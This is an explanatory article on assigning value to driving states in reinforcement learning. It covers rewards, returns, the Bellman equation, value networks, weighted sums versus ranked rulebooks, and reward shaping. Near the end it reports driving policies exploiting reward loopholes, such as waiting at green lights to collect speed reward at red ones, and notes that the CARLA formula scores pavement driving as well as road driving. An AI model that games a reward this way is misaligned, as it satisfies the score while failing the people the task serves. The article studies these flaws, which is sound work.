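# Assigning value to driving states in reinforcement learning: written rewards, learned rewards and value networks

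## States, rewards and values: how driving differs from a board game

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a computer program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions, receiving a numerical score after each one, and adjusting its behaviour to increase the total. In autonomous driving, the decisions are how hard to steer, brake or accelerate, or at a coarser level, when to change lane and whether to pull out at a junction. Board games come with a way to score the program, but for driving somebody has to supply one before learning can begin. Much of the difficulty of valuing a driving situation comes from this.

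### The worth of a position in Go

A game of Go ends with a count that decides the winner. In principle, one can work backwards from that result to find the value of every earlier position, without having to judge whether any stone is well placed. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) describes the procedure on a 4×4 board. It starts from the positions with no legal moves left and marks each as a win or a loss for the player whose turn it is. It then works back through the game, marking a position as a win if at least one legal move leads to a loss for the opponent, and as a loss if every legal move leads to a win for the opponent. When no more positions can be marked this way, the rest count as draws.

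The same procedure is impossible in practice on a full board. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the number of legal positions at about 10¹⁷⁰, with roughly 250 moves to choose from at each turn. Programs therefore estimate the value of a position instead of calculating it exactly. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that plays against itself and scores each finished game −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. A neural network learns to predict that score from any position in the game. Given only the rules of chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training, with some 5,000 specialised processors generating the games. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) reports that AlphaZero's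 predecessor in Go won by 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A program can evidently learn a great deal from a single score at the end of each game, given enough games.

Stockfish worked differently, and the difference matters for driving. It evaluated a position with a weighted sum of features that people had chosen, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, says that no scientist found heuristics of this kind that worked for Go, so the knowledge had to be learned. But even in chess the handwritten score was only a guess about who would win, and if the guess was poor, the program lost games and its makers found out.

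### What a drive lacks

A drive does not end in a win or a loss. Arriving without a collision is a minimum requirement, and an enormous number of different drives meet it. In Go, a win by half a point is worth as much as a win by fifty, but a drive with three near misses is worse than one with none. How much worse depends on how one weighs safety against progress, comfort and the convenience of other road users.

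Traffic law does not provide a complete score for driving, because it forbids acts such as running a red light or speeding but does not grade the many ways of driving legally. Even the violations are hard to score. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) considered using legal penalties as a measure, but found that these include fines, time lost to police and courts, and perhaps time in prison, with no obvious way to convert one into another. Someone would also have to encode the laws and penalties for each region.

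Knox and colleagues point to delay as a further difficulty: much of a drive's value comes at its end, and after an hour on the road it is hard to tell which of thousands of small actions deserves the credit. Go has the same problem, which programs overcame by playing millions of games, but driving has no agreed result to trace back. Driving is harder still because a car's speed and distance from an obstacle vary continuously, while the number of Go positions is finite. The rules of Go also determine exactly what the board looks like after a move, whereas nobody knows for certain what the driver in the next lane will do.

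### Two cars behind a lorry

A small example introduces the vocabulary. Two cars, on separate occasions, are 40 m behind a stationary lorry, one travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and the other at 25 m/s (90 km/h). Each brakes at 7 m/s² after a reaction time of 1 s. A car travelling at v m/s covers v metres before braking and v²/14 metres while braking. The slower car stops in about 31 m, with 9 m to spare. The faster one needs about 70 m, so it hits the lorry after 1.7 s, still doing 20 m/s.

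The *state*, written s, describes the situation at one moment: the position and speed of the ego vehicle (the vehicle that the system controls), the other road users, the road and the signals. Ideally it includes all the present information relevant to predicting the future, so that knowing the past as well would not improve the prediction. This condition is usually called the Markov property, as in Zhu and Zhao's *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021). If the description left out speed, our two cars would be in the same state, and no method could assign them different values. Real sensors miss some relevant information, since a pedestrian may be standing behind the lorry. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore distinguishes what the system observes from the underlying state of the world, and treats the case where they are the same as a simplification.

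An *action*, a, is what the system does in a state. A *policy*, π, is the rule that picks the action. The policy may be random, so π(a | s) is the probability of choosing a in state s. In the example, the policy is to brake as hard as possible once the reaction time has passed.

The *reward* R(s, a, s′) is the number for a single step, in which the system starts in state s, takes action a and ends up in the next state s′. Suppose that each step lasts a tenth of a second, that every metre of progress earns one point, and that a collision costs 1,000. In the first step the slower car earns 1.5 points and the faster car 2.5. Neither has crashed, so neither has paid the penalty. Judged by reward alone the faster car is doing better, and it goes on doing better for sixteen steps in a row. (In motion planning and control, as Knox and colleagues note, the same quantity appears with its sign reversed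 under the name of cost.)

The *return*, G, is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards. Often later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ is the reward for the one after, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 1, every reward counts in full, and if it is 0, only the next step's reward counts.

The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state onwards if the system follows a given policy. If the example ends when the car stops or hits the lorry, the values are as follows.

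| | Car at 15 m/s | Car at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the first 0.1 s | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Value with γ = 1 | 31 | −960 |
| Value with γ = 0.99 per step | 28 | −814 |
| Value with γ = 0.5 per step | 3 | 5 |

With little or no discounting, the car earning more reward is in by far the worse state. Its reward covers only the step just taken, while its value is a forecast of future rewards. That forecast already includes the crash, because no amount of braking can prevent it at this speed and distance.

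In the last row of the table, where γ = 0.5, a collision seventeen steps away counts for only 0.015 points, and the faster car scores higher again. Even a γ of 0.99, at ten steps a second, shrinks a reward ten seconds away to about 37% of its size. Knox and colleagues say the generally accepted practice for tasks with a natural end is to define the problem without discounting. Nearly all the driving papers they examined used discounting anyway, because it helps deep reinforcement learning find a solution.

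A state's value also depends on the policy the car follows. If the next lane were clear and the policy allowed swerving into it, the faster car would have better prospects even at the same speed and distance.

To judge a particular action, we use the *action-value* Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The slower car is safe if it begins to stop now. If it instead held its speed for one more second, treated here as a single action, it would need 46 m to stop and would hit the lorry at about 9 m/s. Without discounting, Q is 31 for stopping now and −960 for waiting. The state is a good one, but the car can delay its stop by only about 0.6 s and still avoid the lorry.

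### The Bellman equation

Values at neighbouring moments have to agree with one another. The return from now on is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state on, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) derives from this the relation that researchers call the Bellman equation. In words, the value of a state equals the reward expected on the next step plus the discounted value of the state expected to follow. In symbols:

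V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) ( R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) )

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The inner sum averages over the possible next states, and the outer sum averages over the actions the policy might take. Without the outer sum, the right-hand side is Q(s, a), so V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over those actions.

The lorry example satisfies the equation. With γ = 1, the faster car earns 2.5 points in the first step and arrives in a state worth −962.5, since 37.5 m of progress and one collision still lie ahead. The sum is −960, the value of the state it started from. The crash therefore lowers the value of every state that leads to it, much as a lost position on the 4×4 board determines the marks on the positions before it. The Go procedure assumes best play by both sides, whereas the equation above evaluates whatever policy the car follows.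 Replacing the average over actions with a maximum gives the equation for the best possible policy. Zhu and Zhao give the corresponding rule for acting, which is to choose the action with the highest Q in each state once the best attainable Q is known.

### Why a table of values will not do

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* notes that the Bellman equation is a system of equations, one for each state. If there are a few thousand states, a computer can solve the system and store the answers in a table. A table can't list every driving state, because speed and distance can take infinitely many values.

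Continuous quantities could be rounded off to fit in a table. If the ego vehicle and five others are each described by four numbers (two for position, one for speed, one for heading), and each number is divided into 100 intervals, the table needs 100²⁴ = 10⁴⁸ entries, without counting traffic lights, road layout or pedestrians. This is the "curse of dimensionality" that Zhu and Zhao describe, in which storage grows exponentially with the number of features. Larger intervals shrink the table but can group together states that should have different values. At 40 m from the lorry, a car can stop in time only if its speed is at most about 17.7 m/s. A table that put all speeds from 15 to 20 m/s in one cell would assign the same value to cars that stop safely and cars that crash.

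The solution is a *function approximator*, a formula with adjustable parameters that takes any state, even a new one, and returns an estimate of its value. Stockfish's weighted sum of chess features was a simple one. Recent driving research mostly uses deep neural networks. A *value network* is a neural network trained to estimate a value function. Training adjusts its parameters to bring its output closer to observed returns or to its own later estimates. The network stores no separate entry for 16.3 m/s, so it has to generalise from the speeds that occurred in training.

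Generalising can cause errors where the true value changes abruptly. In the example, with γ = 1, the true value drops from 40 to −960 as the speed passes 17.7 m/s. A network fitted to scattered examples will tend to smooth out this drop and so overestimate the value of some states just above that speed, where errors are most dangerous.

### Where the signal comes from

The crash counts as bad in this example only because the reward includes a penalty of −1,000, which was an arbitrary choice. Without the penalty, the undiscounted values are 31 for the slower car and 40 for the faster one, which travels nine metres further before it hits the lorry. A perfect value network would still rank the faster car higher. With a penalty of 5 points, the faster car still leads by 35 to 31. The order changes only when the penalty exceeds about 9 points, and neither the physics of braking nor the Bellman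 equation determines whether it should be 10, 1,000 or a million.

AlphaZero did not need a hand-designed reward function for chess, because the rules of the game already define one. Knox and colleagues observe that the reward function in reinforcement learning is often treated as given and fixed, although in practice the correct one is rarely clear.

For driving, the signal must come from elsewhere, and there are four main sources. An engineer can write a formula over quantities that the car or simulator measures, such as distance covered and collisions. An algorithm can infer a reward that would explain recorded human driving. People, or models standing in for them, can judge which of two drives is better or rate drives one at a time. Operators can also record how drives turn out, counting collisions, completed trips and *takeovers*, in which a safety driver takes control from the automated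 system. California's Department of Motor Vehicles already requires companies to report one such outcome measure, the miles driven per disengagement. A disengagement means that the automated mode was switched off, the safety driver took over, or both.

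## What counts as a good drive, and why it resists a single number

The collision penalty in the lorry example was arbitrary, and collisions are only one part of a drive that a designer has to score. Knox and colleagues list eight attributes: progress towards the destination, time spent driving, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel consumption, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside the car. The last includes effects on people in other cars, pedestrians, cyclists, whoever maintains the roads, and the climate. The designer has to find a measure for each attribute and then combine the measures into one number for the whole drive, its *utility*. The rewards from the reward function should then add up to that number.

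Regulators' existing measures are much narrower. Miles per disengagement and miles per collision each combine distance driven with a count of one kind of bad event. The two can also move in opposite directions. A nervous safety driver who takes over early lowers miles per disengagement but raises miles per collision by preventing some collisions.

Most of the attributes also lack an agreed definition. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found no standard for safety, progress or comfort that a reward function could adopt directly. The prevailing industry standard for comfort concerns vibrations that reach the passenger's spine, and it depends on the passenger's age and height, so it is hard to apply to a taxi whose passengers change throughout the day. Nine of the publications they reviewed left comfort out of the reward. They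 also observe that safety and progress conflict as soon as the car leaves its parking space, because moving increases the risk.

### Whose interests count

A passenger late for a flight wants different things from a car than a family living on the street it drives down. Knox and colleagues list stakeholders including passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, nearby pedestrians and residents, and society at large. How much each counts may vary between manufacturers. It may also vary for a single car as it moves between regions with different values and driving habits.

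A designer could write a separate reward function for each setting, or include the setting in what the system observes so that one function covers them all. Either way, someone has to choose the weights, and it is hard to check whether they chose well. Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well a utility function matches the interests of the people it is supposed to serve.

### Three attributes that look easy to measure

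For progress, the obvious measure is the share of the route that the car completes in each step:

(route remaining before the step − route remaining after it) / total length of the route

Over a completed trip these shares add up to 1. Knox and colleagues imagine two taxi services. One always stops exactly halfway, so it scores 0.5 every time. The other completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start, so it scores 1 half the time and 0 the other half, which also averages 0.5. Knox and colleagues say they would certainly prefer the second service for their own commutes, and almost any passenger would presumably agree.

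The measure goes wrong because it treats every kilometre as equally useful. Scoring only arrivals would separate the two services (0 against 0.5), but it would also give a drop-off round the corner from the destination the same score as one across town. Knox and colleagues suspect that the worst place to be dropped is far from both the start and the destination. If so, a trip's value first falls and then rises as the car travels towards the destination, and some unfinished trips are worse than no trip. How much worse depends on the errand. Someone going to a pharmacy for urgent medicine loses more than someone going there for a snack, and the car will rarely know the reason for the trip.

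Legal penalties have no common unit. Even if they were converted to one, the total would cover only the burden on the offender, not the costs to police and courts. A designer who adds those costs has to avoid counting a collision twice, once as a collision and once through the prosecution that follows. Penalties may also be the wrong measure, because a car that treats a speeding fine as a cost will speed whenever the time saved is worth more than the expected fine.

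The reward can miss passenger experience, as it does for the slower car in the lorry example, which brakes hard and stops nine metres short. Its reward records 31 metres of progress and no collision, but not the unpleasant few seconds anyone in the car would have had. Knox and colleagues describe the same problem in ordinary driving. When a driver brakes later than the passenger would like, the passenger is briefly unsure whether the driver has seen the danger, and is frightened even though the situation was safe all along. A survey after each ride would catch some of this, but self-reports are biased and passengers would tire of being asked. Whether people use the service again may be a better indicator, but it is still unclear what exactly the passenger experience attribute is meant to measure.

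### A school bus in Austin

A drive can have some of these attributes and lack others, even on an ordinary road. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up pupils on an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus and stay stopped. An empty driverless Waymo taxi was approaching from the opposite direction.

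*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes what followed. The taxi was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The taxi sent a remote human assistant the query "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before the assistant, in Michigan, answered "No". The taxi then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still extended. The car behind followed, and there was no crash.

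Anyone scoring this drive would have to choose between several readings of it. There were no collisions, but the taxi committed one offence, as did five other vehicles. If the surrounding drivers' behaviour is a guide to what they expected, the taxi was unusual for stopping at all. It had driven lawfully and cautiously until a person gave it a wrong answer. The investigators have not yet determined a probable cause, and the case doesn't show how Waymo's software scores a drive.

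Waymo and its critics have in effect chosen different measures of good driving. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), the company's chief safety officer said that none of the Austin incidents involved a collision and that Waymo is confident its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. The school district counted violations and documented 19. In one, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a taxi stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Both sides could be right, because a fleet can hit fewer children than human drivers do and still break a law meant to protect them.

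Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 for a software update. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has since opened an inquiry into whether the fix worked, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

### Pricing everything in dollars

Once each attribute has a measure, the usual next step is a *weighted sum*, which multiplies each measure by a weight and adds the results. Some simple standards don't fit this form. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a drive succeeds only if it reaches the destination without a collision. Suppose success scores 1 and everything else scores 0. A car that crashes on the way and still arrives must score 0, so arriving can carry no weight. A car that never leaves its parking space has no collision and must also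 score 0, so avoiding collisions can carry no weight either, and the successful drive then scores 0 instead of 1.

Even when a weighted sum is adequate, the weights are hard to choose. Researchers often set them by trial and error, partly because there is no principled way to compare a litre of fuel with a passenger's fear. Knox and colleagues suggest measuring every outcome in money. Their *financial utility function* would give the expected change in net profit that a drive causes, summed over all stakeholders. Outcomes without a market price would be valued at what people are willing to pay for them. They knew of no one who had trained a driving system this way.

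Some of the prices already exist. Government agencies price small reductions in the risk of death using the *value of a statistical life*. In 2020 the American figure was $11.6 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as their base year. At that price, removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $14.20. The department also publishes values for travel time, including separate values for walking and waiting.

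These prices would replace an arbitrary collision penalty with a figure that people outside the company can inspect and dispute. They would also make the trade between time and safety explicit, which some people will dislike. If, for illustration, an hour of a passenger's time is worth $20, then saving a minute is worth 33 cents, the same as avoiding a one-in-43-million risk of death. At these prices, saving one minute on each of 43 million trips would offset one additional death.

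Governments accept trades of this kind when they decide how much to spend on a safer junction. The harder objection is that the passengers save the minutes, while the extra death may be that of a pedestrian who gained nothing. A total over all stakeholders is the same whoever bears the risk. Willingness to pay also depends on ability to pay. The department raises its figure as real incomes grow, and if a manufacturer applied the same principle country by country, its cars would take greater risks with pedestrians in poorer countries.

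### Ranking the rules

The alternative to trading goods against each other is a *ranked order*, in which no amount of a less important good makes up for violating a more important rule. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) worked out a version of this at nuTonomy, a company developing self-driving cars, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They define a *rule* as a function r that gives each trajectory x a number r(x), which is zero if x complies and grows with the violation. A speed-limit rule might return the time spent above the limit, and a rule against harming people might return the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Measuring the size of a violation matters because a car sometimes has only bad options and must take the least bad.

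A *rulebook* is a set of rules with priorities among them. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. If the rules are strictly ranked from most to least important, two trajectories are ordered by the highest-ranked rule on which they differ, just as two words in a dictionary are ordered by the first letter that differs. Some priorities may also be left unspecified, so that some pairs of trajectories can't be compared and the engineers are free to choose. A company can keep one basic rulebook and add local rules for each country, but a new rule has to go at the bottom to leave the existing order intact.

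The two methods give different answers when, for example, a delivery van blocks the lane and its driver is unloading beside it. Our car can wait for three minutes, cross the solid centre line to go around, or pass within the lane, 5 cm closer to the driver than the required clearance. In the weighted sum, the penalties are 5 points per centimetre of missing clearance, 10 per second across the line and 1 per second of delay.

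| Plan | Missing clearance | Time across the line | Delay | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 cm | 0 s | 180 s | 180 |
| Swing wide | 0 cm | 4 s | 10 s | 50 |
| Squeeze past | 5 cm | 0 s | 5 s | 30 |

The weighted sum favours squeezing past. A ranking that puts clearance first, the centre line second and delay last makes the car wait, because squeezing past fails on clearance and swinging wide fails on the centre line. The sum favours waiting only if the penalties exceed 35 points per centimetre of missing clearance and 42.5 points per second across the line, and even those weights are too low if the van stays for ten minutes. Under the ranking, the car waits however long the van stays.

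If staying inside the line ranks above avoiding delay, the car would wait all day rather than spend four seconds across the line, which is absurd. Reversing the order doesn't fix this, because the car would then cross the line to save a single second. A strict ranking can't weigh a small violation of one rule against a large violation of another. Lower rules matter only when trajectories tie on the higher ones, and in practice ties arise mostly because both trajectories stay within some threshold and score zero. The car's choice therefore depends a good deal on where the designer sets the thresholds.

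A ranking of rules can be written as a weighted sum if each rule counts only as kept or broken. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for driving systems, gives each rule the weight 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. With four rules ranked one above another, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule adds a larger penalty than breaking the other three together. But this works by ignoring how badly a rule is broken, so a centimetre of missing clearance gets the same penalty as a metre.

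Ranking the rules also makes moral choices explicit. The method's inventors give an example about liability, in which a car cannot stop in time and must either hit an obstacle in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. If the rule against collisions for which the car is at fault ranks above the rule against other collisions, the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. Applied strictly, that order would also have the car choose a severe collision that was someone else's fault over a minor one that was its own fault.

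### What happened when people judged the rankings

*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) tested an expert ranking against human opinion. 65 annotators with North American driving experience watched pairs of simulated videos, in which a car went through the same traffic situation in two ways, and chose the more reasonable one. The study covered 92 situations and 1,682 pairs. Experts who had not seen the data arranged 14 rules in a rulebook, and the resulting ranking matched the crowd's choice on 78.9% of the pairs it could compare.

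Helou and colleagues also fitted several statistical models to the annotators' choices. One, logistic regression, is in effect a weighted sum of the same rule violations with weights learned from data, so it can be compared directly with the rulebook. It reached 79.1%, against 78.4% for the rulebook with a small decision tree to settle the pairs it left open, a difference well within the margin of error. A random forest, which is more flexible but harder to interpret, reached 82.3%. The median annotator agreed with the crowd's verdict 84.1% of the time.

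On average, then, it made little difference whether the rules were weighed or ranked, but the individual failures were very different. In one pair, a car either passed far too close to a vehicle on its right or strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranked staying on the correct side higher, so it rated the close pass as better. All 14 annotators disagreed. In another pair, the car hit either a pedestrian or a vehicle. The rulebook and 29 of 34 annotators rated hitting the vehicle as better, while the logistic regression and the random forest rated hitting the pedestrian as better. Two methods with the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how much harm their mistakes would do. For a car that will meet millions of situations, I think that is a reason to rank at least the most serious rules.

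The evidence is limited because the simulated world had sunny weather and no traffic lights or bicycles, the other road users did not react to the car, and the videos did not always show clearly whether a collision had occurred. Comfort is also hard to judge from a video.

Chang and colleagues tested a newer set of rules, sorted into groups, on the same judgements. One fixed order of the groups matched the crowd's judgements 80.9% of the time. They attribute much of the shortfall to disagreement among people, but that can't explain all of it. On the pairs where the annotators in the earlier study were closest to unanimous, the earlier rulebook with its decision tree still got about 13% wrong. Part of the shortfall seems to arise because the right order changes with the situation. When Chang and colleagues let the order vary by situation, agreement rose to about 86%, though some of that rise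 was inevitable because they chose each order to fit the judgements.

One of their cases suggests that a fixed order misses how a situation arose. Several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The standard order favours a swerve or lane change to restore the clearance, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course, apparently because the pedestrians had closed the gap themselves. Chang and colleagues describe two cases from real driving. A Waymo car swerved into the next lane, and nearly into oncoming traffic, when a scooter rider fell in front of it, and a Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. An order that puts safety first, then the rules of the road, then comfort permits the Waymo's manoeuvre but forbids the Tesla's, which some passengers would have welcomed.

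### Leaving the weights open

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning* postpones the choice of weights. The system keeps a separate return for each attribute, so the value of a state is a list of numbers, such as expected progress, expected collisions and expected fuel use. It learns a set of policies that balance these attributes differently. When somebody later supplies weights, the system uses them to compute a weighted sum for each policy and picks the policy with the highest total, without retraining. Knox and colleagues see this as an advantage when the importance of an attribute changes over time. If petrol becomes more expensive, an operator can raise the weight on fuel right away.

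In the van example, the system would store three columns of the table and omit the last. An engineer setting the penalty for missing clearance could then work out that it must exceed 9 points per centimetre before swinging wide scores better than squeezing past. But the car cannot choose a plan until the penalty is set, and the engineer cannot tell from the stored columns whether 10 points would be better than 8.

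## Rewards written by hand from measured quantities

To write a reward by hand, an engineer chooses quantities that the car or the simulator can measure and decides how many points each adds or subtracts. Most driving rewards use the same few quantities, and the table gives a typical way to score each. Most entries follow GIGAFLOW, a driving simulator and training system that Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) built at Apple and described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*.

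| Quantity | Typical score | Dense or sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 1 point per metre of route covered | Dense |
| Arrival | 1 point on coming within a few metres of the goal | Sparse |
| Speed | A small bonus per second while the car moves along its lane faster than 2.5 m/s | Dense |
| Collision | A fixed penalty, plus 0.1 points for each m/s of speed | Sparse |
| Lane position | A penalty per second that grows with distance from the lane centre | Dense |
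| Acceleration and jerk | A penalty for each step with acceleration above 3 m/s² or jerk above 5 m/s³ | Dense |
| Time to collision | A penalty for each step in which it is below a threshold, such as 3 s | Dense |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt. A *dense* term can change the score at almost any step, while a *sparse* term changes it only when a particular event occurs. Arrivals and collisions matter most to the people in the car, but a program that begins by steering almost at random will hardly ever arrive, so a reward for arrival alone would give it very little to learn from.

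Designers therefore add dense terms, sometimes by making a sparse one dense. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, describes a small bonus for every step without a collision. The car then receives some reward for avoiding crashes long before it has learned to finish a route.

The form of a term matters as well as its weight. Under the acceleration rule in the table, braking at 2.9 m/s² incurs no penalty, and braking at 7 m/s² incurs the same penalty per step as braking at 3.5 m/s². A car travelling at 15 m/s stops in 2.1 s at 7 m/s² and in 4.3 s at 3.5 m/s², so the harsher stop incurs half the total penalty. If the penalty grew with the square of the deceleration, the harsher stop would incur twice the total penalty of the gentler one.

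The length of a time step also affects the total penalty. GIGAFLOW trains with steps of 0.3 s and runs its long test drives with steps of 0.066 s, so a fixed penalty per step would penalize the same braking about four and a half times as much in the test drives. Multiplying a term by the duration of the step avoids this, and GIGAFLOW does so for speed and lane position but not for comfort.

*Time to collision* is the gap to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In the lorry example it is 2.7 s for the slower car and 1.6 s for the faster one, so a threshold of 2 s would penalise only the faster car, which is going to crash. But if the faster car were 68 m from the lorry, it would still crash, because it needs almost 70 m to stop, and its time to collision would be slightly longer than the slower car's, though both round to 2.7 s. Any threshold that penalised the faster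 car would then penalise the slower one too, because the measure assumes constant speed and ignores braking distance. Time to collision is a useful warning sign, but it can't replace a forecast of what will happen.

### The CARLA formula of 2017

CARLA is an open-source simulator of urban driving. Its makers, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, published a reward for it in 2017 that shows how designers combined such terms at the time. In the form in which Knox and colleagues restate it, the reward for one step is

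r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

The symbol Δ means the change since the previous step.

- d is the distance travelled towards the goal, in metres.
- v is the speed, in km/h.
- c is the total collision damage so far, in the simulator's own units.
- s is the share of the car that overlaps the pavement, from 0 to 1.
- o is the share that overlaps the opposite lane, from 0 to 1.

The formula gives one point for each metre of progress. When the slower car in the lorry example starts to brake, it gains about 1.5 points for the distance it covers in a tenth of a second and loses about 0.13 for the drop in speed. Braking from 54 km/h to a standstill loses it 2.7 points for speed in total, which it regains when it returns to 54 km/h. Likewise, the car loses 2 points when it drives fully onto the pavement and regains them when it drives off, so without discounting, a drive along the pavement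 can score as highly as one on the road.

### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

A designer may add a term because it measures something people want, or because it helps the program learn. Adding a term for the second reason is called *reward shaping*. The program learns from the sum of the true reward, which measures the outcome, and the shaping reward, which guides the program toward a good outcome.

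Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed used shaping, usually without separating it from the true reward. The shaping encouraged behaviours such as staying near the lane centre, overtaking, steering straight and not changing lanes. These are often good ideas, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The danger is hard to notice because shaping can speed up learning while lowering the quality of the best driving the program will ever reach.

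In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ(s), a number for each state that says roughly how promising it is. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose that a drive passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. The shaping rewards add this much to its return:

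(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these terms cancel. The terms in Φ(s₂) and every later state before s_T cancel in the same way, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a drive can end, shaping adds only −Φ(s₀) to the return. The same is true for a task without an end if the potential is bounded, because the discount shrinks γᵀΦ(s_T) towards zero. The car cannot change the state it starts from, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount. The same argument works from any state, so shaping changes the action-value Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action, the best action stays the same. Researchers call this property *policy invariance*.

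Suppose a car starts 1,000 m from its destination, the potential is minus the number of metres remaining, and γ is 1. Driving three metres towards the destination earns 3 points and driving three metres away loses 3, so circling the block earns nothing overall. A car that arrives collects 1,000 points from shaping.

A car that crashes halfway has collected 500 points, and it receives another 500 at the moment of the crash because the potential is zero wherever a drive ends. The hint therefore adds 1,000 points to every drive, and the crash is penalised only through the true reward. Without the points added at the end, a car that drove further before crashing would score higher, and progress would become part of the goal. The lorry example had a reward of this kind, which is why, without a collision penalty, the car that crashed scored higher than the one that stopped.

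Shaping can speed up learning even though it adds the same total to every drive, because the points arrive sooner. The program learns at once that a turn took it closer to the destination. The ideal potential would be the value of each state under the best policy. By the Bellman equation, the best action in any state would then have an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action a negative one, so the car could choose correctly by looking one step ahead. Nobody has that potential at the outset, and the theorem guarantees only that shaping doesn't change which policy is best, not that a program will find it.

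### Paying a car to stay in the middle of its lane

A bonus for being near the lane centre has no such guarantee. The car receives it at every step, so the bonuses don't cancel, and their total depends on how long the car stays there.

Its effect can be seen in the earlier example of the delivery van blocking the lane. If the car also earns 1 point per second for staying centred in its lane, it collects 180 points during the three-minute wait, which cancels the penalty for waiting. Swinging wide loses ten seconds and squeezing past loses five, so the bonus can reduce their penalties only from 50 to 40 and from 30 to 25. Waiting behind the van is now the best plan, although the designer only wanted to teach the car to keep its lane.

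The same hint is harmless as a potential. If Φ is minus the distance from the lane centre, the car loses points as it moves out to pass the van and regains them when it returns. (With discounting, the factor γ in the formula makes the cancellation exact.)

A designer can also limit the harm by keeping the bonus small. GIGAFLOW gives a continuing bonus for staying centred, but even at the highest weight used in training, a car that sat perfectly centred for a whole six-minute episode would earn about 0.22 points from it, compared with 1 point for reaching a single goal. Such a bonus could still change a close decision, but it cannot make sitting still more attractive than driving to the goal.

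### One source of points or many

Early experiments often used very simple rewards, such as forward speed with the drive ending at any violation. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports that these succeeded only where there was no other traffic, and that later designers added terms to give the program more guidance. A well-known example is the reward for Roach, a planner for CARLA. It rewards the car for matching a desired speed, position and orientation, which handwritten rules calculate at every step.

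Jaeger and colleagues object that a car rewarded for following the rules has no reason to drive better than the rules prescribe. The reward terms can also create loopholes. With the Roach reward, some policies learned to wait at green lights. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car there receives the full speed reward. Lights in CARLA often have long red phases and short green ones, so a car that waited through a green could soon collect more reward at the next red. In many training runs the policies eventually stopped doing this, but even then the cars tended to slow down as they approached green lights.

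Their alternative has only one source of points:

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes in the step. Each p is a *soft penalty* factor, which equals 1 if the car obeys a rule and is smaller if it does not. For example, if the factor for speeding is 0.5, a car that completes 0.1% of the route in a step earns 0.05 points if it is speeding, instead of 0.1. Serious violations such as collisions end the drive. T is an extra penalty of 1 point for a collision or running a red light, and is otherwise zero.

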